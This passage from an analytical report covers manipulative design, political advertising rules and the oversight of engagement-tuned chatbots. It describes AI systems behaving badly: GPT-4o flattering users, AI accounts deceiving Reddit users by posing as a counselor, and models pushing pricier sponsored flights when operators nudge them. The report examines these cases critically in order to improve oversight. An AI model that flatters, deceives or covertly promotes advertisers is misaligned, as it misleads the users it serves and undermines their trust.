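The states seem to have achieved more. Common Cause's *Feds Are ‘Begging’ Congress to Stop Trump Donation Scam*, which reprints part of a Daily Beast article, reports that Democrats used the boxes less after several state attorneys general investigated and a lawsuit involving WinRed began in Minnesota. Few Republicans appeared to have followed. The Democrats changed their conduct, but the article doesn't give a count of donation pages. Republican fundraisers also knew about the investigations, so something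 else probably contributed, perhaps the reaction of Democrats' own donors. Complaints about WinRed continued. ActBlue's *WinRed’s “No Comment” Speaks Volumes* lists press reports from 2024 and 2025, including two about recurring donations, though ActBlue has an interest in publicizing its rival's problems.

### The Amazon Prime settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was able to do more about a similar trick in online shopping. In 2023 it sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership program, without their informed consent. The agency put the number of people affected at about 35 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

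Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes the designs at issue. Amazon gave the price and renewal terms little prominence, and to decline membership, shoppers had to click a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". To cancel, members had to get through a long series of pages that Amazon called "Iliad".

The FTC relied heavily on Amazon's own records. Internal documents often mentioned "accidental" sign-ups, and one employee described the practice of driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". Amazon's internal tests of page designs also served as evidence. Companies normally run such tests to find out which page sells more, but in court the tests can also show that a company knew how a confusing page affected customers and had a clearer one available.

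The trial began in September 2025, after the judge had rejected several of Amazon's defenses, and Amazon and the FTC settled within days. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to explain clearly how enrollment and cancellation work, and to get customers' express consent before charging them. Amazon maintained that it had always followed the law (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025).

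According to the FTC, Amazon simplified cancellation in April 2023, shortly before the agency sued. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator's pressure demonstrably changed a design. Only Amazon has the data to determine whether accidental sign-ups have become rarer.

Enforcement was slow. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) says that EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners had criticized the design more than four years earlier. The settlement may also have been cheap for Amazon. The $2.5 billion is about $71 for each of the 35 million people, roughly half the $139 price of a year's membership. If the average person who joined by accident stayed for more than six months, Amazon took in more than it paid, but many of them may have left much sooner.

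The law behind the Amazon penalty covers goods and services sold online, but not political donations. One federal agency could therefore win $2.5 billion from Amazon, while another could only write to Congress about much the same trick in political fundraising.

### What ad archives show

Remedies such as refunds can't undo political persuasion, and most governments are reluctant to judge political messages, so many have turned to transparency instead. A public ad archive typically shows a political ad, who paid for it, roughly how much they spent and what kinds of people saw it. Facebook opened its archive in 2018. Archives are meant to help journalists, opponents and researchers notice problems, and to make advertisers behave better because they know others can see their ads.

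Researchers have used the ad archives. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) draws on more than 110,000 ads that parties and candidates in 25 countries ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2024 European elections. Nobody outside Meta could have studied who saw these ads without an archive.

The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, audited Meta's and Google's archives for the same elections. According to a summary by its Belgian and Luxembourg branch, EDMO BELUX, parties in 15 countries published 30,000 ads and spent €8.7 million. The archives only partly met the transparency requirements that EU law was about to impose, and the data took a lot of work to clean.

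The EU has also used the Digital Services Act, its main law on large online platforms, to make companies repair their ad archives. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later over its ad archive, misleading design and obstacles to researchers, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2025). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for opening up its data and gave it six months to carry it out. X therefore has until January 2027, three years after the case began.

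TikTok settled faster and paid no fine. Its commitments include showing each ad in full with the links it contained and updating the archive more quickly, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. They bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

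Better ad archives do not necessarily improve advertising. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the Digital Services Act had not yet made clear whether platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. Days later, the Commission began collecting evidence for technical guidelines on the archives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026).

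Archives have a more basic gap for message testing because they contain only the ads that ran. If the library campaign advertised its winning message, an archive would include the line about the price of a coffee, but not the rejected drafts, the survey experiment or the group's use of vote intention rather than clicks to score its messages. An outsider could not tell from the archive whether a campaign had tested its ads at all. Upworthy has shown that an organization can publish its losing versions, but it did so voluntarily.

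### Penalties and limits on targeting

The Cambridge Analytica scandal led to penalties for misusing data. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the most the law then allowed and equal to about six minutes of the company's revenue that year. Facebook paid in 2019 without admitting liability. Cambridge Analytica's parent group was fined £15,000 for ignoring an order to give an American academic the data it held about him. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay the FTC $5 billion and accept new privacy controls.

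Publicity had more effect on Cambridge Analytica than the fines did. The company closed in May 2018, before any of these penalties, because the publicity had driven away its clients.

Platforms also restricted targeting voluntarily. In late 2019, Twitter stopped selling political ads worldwide, and Google limited the targeting of election ads to age, gender and general location, as *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) describes. In 2022, Meta removed targeting categories based on sensitive matters such as religion and political beliefs, but advertisers could still upload their own lists of people.

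These limits changed what campaigns could buy, but mostly by removing options they seldom used. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) is an opinion article by a researcher who has tracked targeting on Meta's platforms in more than 113 elections. It reports that the median share of spending on ads with three or more targeting criteria was about 7%. Advertisers most often used one criterion, usually location. In Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment, targeting by one characteristic persuaded people as much as targeting by four. A rule against combining many details about a person would therefore leave campaigns most of the benefit of targeting.

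Some small parties had more to lose from limits on targeting. Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) describes how Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minorities, found its voters on Facebook by targeting people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. An advertiser could have used the same categories to try to keep those people from voting, and a platform can't easily allow one use and prevent the other.

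### Europe without paid political ads

EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which took effect on October 10, 2025, goes further than any of these limits. According to the European Commission, political ads must carry a label and state who paid for them and how much they cost. Advertisers need people's separate consent to target them online using personal data, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as religion or political opinion. The regulation provides for a central EU archive that keeps each online ad for seven years.

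Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU shortly before the regulation took effect, although it did not ban them. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. Meta also had little money at stake. In the Irish Examiner's *Meta's ban on political ads will mean less transparency and more slop*, a former Facebook sales representative recalls having no revenue target for political ads, which the company sold in Europe mainly to win goodwill from governments after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

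Most political ads disappeared, but many still ran. University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram in early 2026 and found more than 500 by Dutch parties or local candidates, according to Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"*. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that Irish politicians were still advertising in September.

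The most detailed evidence comes from Cyprus, which elected a parliament in May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) searched ad archives for the names of parties and 753 candidates, then raised their findings with Meta and TikTok. TikTok has banned political ads since 2019.

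| Platform | Political ads found | Removals before the meeting | Removals after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | At most 4 in a day | 687 within 30 hours |
| TikTok | 887 | 1 in about seven months | 631 within five days |
| Google | 15 | — | — |

This is the best evidence that an archive can change a company's conduct. The work took two people about a month each. The sudden rise in removals leaves little doubt about the cause, but the removals came too late to keep most of the ads from voters. Meta had removed fewer than 1% of them while they were running, so most of the 687 must already have finished running.

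The researchers credit Google's better result to its checks on who buys ads. Meta asked advertisers whether an ad was political but did not check whether they were candidates, and one candidate went on advertising after 19 violations. Google verified advertisers' identities, and only one got through. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, says that outsiders can hardly find out what an ad contained once Google removes it for breaking its rules. Google's archive could therefore appear to contain few violations partly because the worst ads are missing.

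An EU regulation meant to make political advertising more transparent has so far made it less so. Google deleted seven years of European political ads from its archive. The EU's archive opened only on October 12, 2026, as a voluntary pilot with no date for compulsory use, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). Researchers have meanwhile had to depend on what campaigns report about themselves. In 2025, an AlgoSoc author tracked 65 Dutch campaigns on a national transparency site. Only 43 stated which media they had used, and the biggest spender, at €2.4 million, did not.

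### How campaigns adapted, and who gained

In April 2026, Hungary held the first closely watched national election under the ban. Its ruling party, Fidesz, had dominated online political advertising. *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, calculates that actors linked to Fidesz spent €9.2 million on political ads in the first nine months of 2025, or 87% of all such spending on Google and Meta in the country.

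After the ban, Fidesz organized supporters to share and comment on its posts and published far more short videos. Allied pages without the party's name also spread its messages, often in more divisive language. Journalists uncovered a network of about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that promoted Fidesz politicians' posts. Some allies kept buying ads. Liberties reports that one pro-government organization spent at least €200,000 on 183 ads between October and late March, and that Meta later classified 84% of them as political. Hungary still had no working authority to enforce the regulation, so advertisers who hid the political nature of their ads ran little risk of a national penalty.

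Attempts to influence voters seem to have reached fewer people after the ban. Liberties concludes that the ban only made such attempts harder to trace, and it may be right that there were no fewer of them. But Fidesz's allies had been spending about €1 million a month on ads before the ban, and the organization with 183 ads spent about €35,000 a month afterwards. Other allies also advertised, so total spending did not fall that far, but Political Capital agrees that most ads disappeared. It also found that the supporter networks added only modestly to the party's reach and that paid ads had worked much better.

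The ban also changed which messages do well. Parties had been able to test ads for persuasion and pay to show the most persuasive ones to people who would never have looked for them. Without ads, they depend on the platform's ranking, which favors posts that get reactions.

In Hungary, the ban seems to have helped the opposition. Tisza party candidates had fewer followers than their Fidesz rivals but got twice as many reactions. Polish analysts cited in Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026) concluded that the ban had shifted the online balance of power from Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar. According to UTS (2026), Hungarian fact-checkers thought the ban had done more good than harm because it disrupted Fidesz's propaganda, even though fake videos and Russian-backed disinformation had also spread. Tisza won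 the election, but the reach of posts doesn't measure votes, and a party popular enough to win would probably have attracted more reactions even without the ban.

In Germany, the ban mostly removed ads by mainstream parties. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation*, by the ad-tracking group Who Targets Me, reports that the far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of the roughly €14 million spent on political ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the two largest mainstream parties each spent about five times as much as the AfD. The group argues that the ban probably helped shape the AfD's result in the September 2026 election in Saxony-Anhalt.

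The spending figures show who lost a campaign tool, but not how many votes it had won them. In the US experiment that removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, researchers detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. The AfD had also done well in 2025, when its rivals could still outspend it, so the ban explains at most a small part of its success.

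According to an AlgoSoc article, centrist parties accounted for at least half of political ad spending on Meta in eight of ten EU countries, which makes Germany more typical than Hungary. The article also describes a Dutch Facebook page that posted racist AI-generated images and, without needing to buy ads, got more engagement than any national politician. Journalists discovered that two far-right members of parliament were running it.

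### Free-speech objections

People who make a free-speech case against regulating political ads can point to parties like Denk. Established politicians can get on television, and provocative ones can attract attention online. New candidates and small parties may be able to do neither, and ads are a cheap way for them to reach people who have never heard of them. The AlgoSoc piece, which supports transparency rules, gives the examples of parties for pensioners and animal rights, and of a candidate for mayor who needs to reach only one town. Meta's ban also covers ads about social issues, so it affects charities and campaign groups that don't run for office.

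Disclosure rules can reduce speech by making political ads more trouble than they are worth, even though such rules seem milder than limits on targeting. A US appeals court accepted this argument in 2019, in *Washington Post v. McManus*, when it stopped Maryland from applying a law on online political ads to newspapers. The law required websites to publish details of who had bought political ads and to keep records for the state. The judges noted that Google had already stopped taking political ads in Maryland. The same thing happened on a much larger scale when Google and Meta stopped taking political ads in the EU, although the EU regulation went beyond disclosure. Who Targets Me thinks the platforms would probably have kept taking them if the EU had required only transparency and checks on advertisers' identities.

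When the Commission announced its fine against X, Chan (2025) wrote in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that the fine risked renewing tensions with Washington over free speech. The US government has since joined X's effort to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The free-speech argument is a weak objection to this particular decision. The Commission penalized X for misleading design, a poor ad archive and obstacles to researchers, and none of those findings required X to remove a post.

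The strength of the objection depends on what a rule regulates. A ban on pre-checked donation boxes restricts no message, and a campaign can still ask for weekly donations as forcefully as it likes. A rule requiring campaigns to publish their message tests would be harder to defend. It would fill the main gap in ad archives, but it would also expose rejected drafts to a campaign's opponents, and those drafts are closer to private conversation than to advertising.

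### Experiments without consent

Message tests are also experiments on people, who usually don't know they are taking part. This became controversial in 2014, when Facebook and Cornell University researchers published a study of "emotional contagion". For a week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed what they wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used only about one fewer positive word in every thousand.

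Nobody had asked these users for consent beyond Facebook's general terms. Cornell's ethics board had decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern, which noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. Those rules mainly cover government-funded research, and they define research as work intended to produce generalizable knowledge. Under that definition, a company that compares two feeds to choose one is doing product development rather than research. The user's experience may be the same in both cases, but the company attracts scrutiny mainly when it publishes its findings.

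Facebook responded by setting up an internal review process for research. For the 2020 election studies with outside academics, Meta experimented only on users who had agreed to take part. This documented change applies to published research, not to the tests the company runs every day to improve its products.

Academic review can fail too. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Neither the members nor the moderators knew. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor, among others, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they posted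 1,783 comments and received 137 of the marks members award when a comment changes their view.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in advance. It warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, a spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers did not follow the recommendations.

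The researchers faced consequences only after the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review of future studies, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Publicity had an effect where the committee's advice had not, but only after the accounts had deceived people, and the public lost whatever it could have learned from the study. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, calls the experiment unethical but defends the need for independent research of this kind, done openly.

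The moderators announced their discovery on April 26, 2025. A day earlier, OpenAI had released its flattering update of GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users. The company had first tried the update on a small share of users in an A/B test, which no ethics committee had to approve.

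## Oversight of language models tuned on users' reactions

On May 2, 2025, a week after that release, OpenAI announced changes to how it approves new models. It would test candidates for sycophancy before release and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, as it already did with safety risks. Staff could block a model based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. The company also planned to let some users opt in to testing early versions, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

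Under these rules, the testers who felt that the April update was slightly off could have stopped it. The rules let managers hold back a model that users like, but they don't remove the commercial reasons for releasing it.

### Which promises outsiders can check

Some results of the sycophancy tests are public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported a score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. Outsiders can also question the models directly. Isley and colleagues did so in 2026 and found that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed almost no favoritism toward the person they were talking to.

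Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company has ever blocked a launch because of a model's behavior, or how much weight it now gives A/B test results. Sam Altman's request in December 2025 for better use of user signals suggests that the company still gives users' reactions a lot of weight.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, reports how often Claude was sycophantic in real conversations. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% about relationships. A developer that watched only the average would miss this difference. The spirituality figure is hard to interpret because a classifier could count ordinary respect for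 someone's faith as flattery. Anthropic built the classifier and holds the conversations, so others can't repeat the measurement.

User complaints are an unreliable substitute for tests. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of answers, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed tactics such as false claims of authority, but they often missed flattery or took it for normal chatbot manners. Some preferred a manipulative answer even after recognizing the manipulation, because the answer was comforting or convenient. The study is small, but it suggests why users caught GPT-4o's absurd compliments within days and might never report milder ones.

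### Persuasion and the definition of severe harm

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of the most serious risks from its models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, graded persuasion from low to critical, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025).

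The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. The flattering update reached all users ten days later. To be tracked under the new version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks need solutions from society as a whole. Fortune reported that some safety experts praised the revised framework's clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

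Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, and campaign messages rarely move many votes. But the British experiments showed that persuasion is clearly measurable, and a rule that requires harm to be immediate or irremediable is badly suited to gradual changes in opinion. A chatbot that slowly made hundreds of millions of people more certain of their views might never count as harmful under that rule, however large the total effect.

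OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its description of how models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The ban and the investigations target people who misuse a model. Neither would have helped when GPT-4o began flattering its users, because nobody was misusing it.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that could cause harm on a severe scale.

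To comply with new EU and Californian rules, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The risk includes influence operations and election interference. The framework sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

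Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, whose harm depends on how many accounts they run and how many people they reach. A laboratory test of one conversation can't measure either. But OpenAI can't learn from monitoring whether ChatGPT is changing ordinary users' opinions, because that requires a control group. The company could create one, since it already gives different models to randomly chosen users. It would have to ask some of them for their opinions on an issue, in addition to counting their ratings and visits.

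The ban on campaigning has been easiest to enforce when the use was public. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes chatbot versions of three candidates in the 2024 presidential race. OpenAI suspended those of Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but Kennedy's returned using another company's model.

Private drafting is much harder to notice. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, a 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, found that 71% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used AI to write emails, fundraising copy and speeches. It describes ChatGPT as the Republicans' tool and Claude as the Democrats'. The published figures don't link tools to tasks, but OpenAI's ban seems unlikely to have stopped campaigns from writing with ChatGPT. Only 32% of the Democrats and 10% of the Republicans worked at organizations with a formal AI policy, and the percentages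 imply that these groups were nine people and three.

### Advertising as a new incentive

A chatbot funded by subscriptions gains little directly from an extra conversation, which costs money to run. If it carries advertising, each conversation is another chance to earn revenue. ChatGPT began carrying ads in February 2026. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

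OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) before it sold any ads. It said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that no ads would appear near subjects such as politics or health. It also said that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, repeating a 2025 promise described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*.

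The promise about time spent could be true and still leave most of the incentive in place. OpenAI has used return visits to choose between models and has set targets for daily users. Someone who comes back more often sees more ads, even if each conversation is short. At Chai, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back a month later, so a company can ignore time spent and still select models that make users return habitually.

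OpenAI has explained how it keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates. Search Engine Land provides a little outside evidence, reporting that only 3.63% of advertisers in one dataset were also cited in ChatGPT's answers.

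The low overlap is reassuring but doesn't settle whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers. A company might appear in both places because it sells a good product, and an answer could favor an advertiser's kind of product without citing the advertiser. A stronger test would track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts advertising, compared with similar companies that don't advertise. Advertisers can't do much of this checking themselves because they can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

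OpenAI said in a March 2026 update that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. These measures are internal, so outsiders have had to collect their own data. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses who sees the ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the audit behind that article used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads.

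Most outside audits have to use fake accounts because companies don't cooperate and the law limits access, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains. It is hard to make these accounts representative of real users. Suppose a chatbot treated 2% of users differently, as in the experiment with vulnerable simulated users. A random set of 91 accounts would include about two of these users on average, and 16% of such sets would include none. Researchers can deliberately imitate vulnerable users, but only if they know who is likely to be vulnerable. They may also face legal trouble for using false identities, which *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses.

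Models will promote products if their operators ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes research by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much after mild encouragement from the operator. The paper itself found that a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. But users need a reason to be suspicious before they ask, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a study in which 49% failed to notice ads embedded in answers.

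The same paper ranks advertising in chatbots by how deeply it intervenes. In the shallowest form, a company pays to have a product mentioned, and an auditor can look for the mention. In the deepest, a system gradually changes what users want. No single answer would reveal this, so detecting it would require following users over time. ChatGPT's labeled ads are a shallow form, so the larger concern is that advertising revenue will affect how OpenAI trains ChatGPT to answer.

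### What the law reaches

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that violate either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

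Under the act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, and harm can accumulate over time. This matters for models that learn to manipulate through training without anyone planning it. Still, the act's thresholds are high. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that took the user's side made people less willing to apologize. A regulator would struggle to show that this was significant harm, or that agreement alone counts as a manipulative technique. A chatbot that encouraged a vulnerable person's drug habit would be a much clearer case.

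American states have begun by regulating companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. For users the operator knows to be minors, it also requires reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue.

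An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed this provision before passing the bill. As a result, neither state's companion law prevents a company from training a chatbot on return visits or thumbs-up ratings.

The reminders may not do much about sycophancy either, since knowing that advice came from an AI did not weaken its effect in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

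The Federal Trade Commission can examine companies' internal practices more closely. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm, especially to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It was still demanding testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

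Investigators can use these powers to obtain training signals and test results that other outsiders never see. For example, Amazon's internal tests of its Prime pages helped the FTC in its case against the company. But investigators can obtain only what a company recorded. If OpenAI never measured whether a model changed users' opinions, they can't get the answer with a subpoena. The public may also learn little unless an investigation ends in a lawsuit or settlement.

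### Labels on AI campaign ads

At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Most of these laws require only a label, and only on ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. Many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, or only to ads intended to harm a candidate. Spencer Pratt, who ran for office in California in 2026, shared unlabeled AI videos of himself and his opponents. The videos may have been legal if they were not meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

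FiftyPlusOne describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants that added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos. Viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted their content less and were less receptive to the message. If a disclaimer also lowers trust in real footage, it partly penalizes the use of AI, as well as helping people identify what is false. This gives campaigns a reason to avoid labels, perhaps by using AI for writing, which the laws mostly don't cover.

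A label also doesn't show how a campaign chose its message. A language model could write 1,000 versions of an attack and test them on simulated voters. If an actor then read the winning version on camera, most of these laws would not require a label.

| Measure | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' sycophancy tests | Answers to test questions | Effects on real users |
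| Developers' A/B tests | Ratings, choices and patterns of use | Changes in users' opinions and relationships |
| Audits with simulated accounts | Answers and ads shown to those accounts | Training signals and product tests |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Reminders and procedures for users in crisis | Training for approval or return visits |
| EU ban on manipulation | Techniques that cause significant harm | Small effects on many people |
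| FTC demands | Internal records, including signals and tests | Anything the company never measured |
| Labels on campaign ads | Synthetic images, audio and video of candidates | How the campaign selected its message |

### Would the proposed remedies work?

One proposal is to make developers disclose their reward signals. X's published code shows how this could help, since it let researchers see how heavily the company weighted replies. A list of signals without their weights would reveal little, because halving one weight can greatly increase flattery, as in the earlier calculation.

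Even disclosing the weights might not have exposed the problem with GPT-4o, since OpenAI knew them and each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. Disclosure is more useful for telling outsiders what to test. If a developer announces that it has added thumbs-up ratings, researchers can check the next model for flattery. Publishing takes little effort, but it gives information to competitors and to anyone who wants to manipulate the ratings.

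Disclosure would be more useful if developers also had to keep records of their tests, including the versions they rejected. A scholar found the fault in Upworthy's experiments years later because the site's records had survived. Storage is cheap, but records of conversations raise privacy problems. Companies also know that records can be used against them in court, so a duty to keep test results could lead some to run fewer tests for harm unless regulators also require a minimum set.

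Independent researchers could use these records to check a company's conclusions. But the results of the April 2025 A/B test would not have been enough, because they were favorable. Researchers would have needed to choose which outcomes to measure, such as whether each version corrected users' mistakes or made users more certain that they were right in a quarrel. Meta's work with academics on the 2020 election shows that a company can let outsiders help design experiments on consenting users. It also shows the risk of depending on the company, which made emergency changes to its ordinary feed during the study. An agreement on access should require companies to report such changes.

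Measuring accuracy alongside persuasion has the strongest experimental support. In the British study, a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an older one but much less accurate, and a test of persuasion alone would have shown only the improvement. This is also fairly cheap to measure, because a language model can do most of the fact-checking. The British results suggest that correcting false claims would not make a model much less persuasive. But a model can mislead without making a false claim, as the slanted historical summaries did, so one-sidedness needs a separate test.

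Training on delayed ratings instead of instant approval would address the reward for flattery more directly. Anderson and colleagues proposed training models for users' long-term well-being but acknowledged that a developer can't easily tell which answer caused a later outcome. A developer choosing between two models doesn't need to know this. It can randomly assign each user one model for a month, ask at the end whether the model's advice was good, and compare the average ratings.

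Suppose 70% of the people who used the old model are glad of its advice a month later, compared with 68% of those who used a more flattering one. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 8,400 responses per version. If one user in ten responds, the developer needs about 168,000 users across both versions, or about 0.014% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. The main drawback is the month's delay, which is hard to accept for a company that competes by releasing models quickly. Chai has already run month-long randomized tests, though it used them to measure return visits.

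Delayed ratings could still favor flattery. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing after a quarrel, that person may still believe a month later that the advice was right. Asking whether the quarrel ended would be more informative than asking for another rating, but also more intrusive. No published experiment has yet shown that training on delayed ratings makes a chatbot less sycophantic, so for now there is a stronger case for using them to choose between models than for training on them.

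Most of these remedies work only if the developer runs the model as its own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can train it privately on clicks or changes of opinion. The original developer has no conversations to monitor or A/B tests to share. In the British experiments, a reward model made a small version of Llama at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need the best model available.

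When an open model is released, researchers can test its accuracy and sycophancy more freely than a closed model's, but they can't test a private copy that a campaign later retrains. Rules about reward signals or test records would therefore have to apply to whoever tunes and uses the model. The EU's ban and the companion-chatbot laws already cover companies that build services on someone else's model. But a regulator could enforce them against a campaign's private system only after learning that it exists, most likely from a former employee, a leaked document or a voter who saved the conversation.
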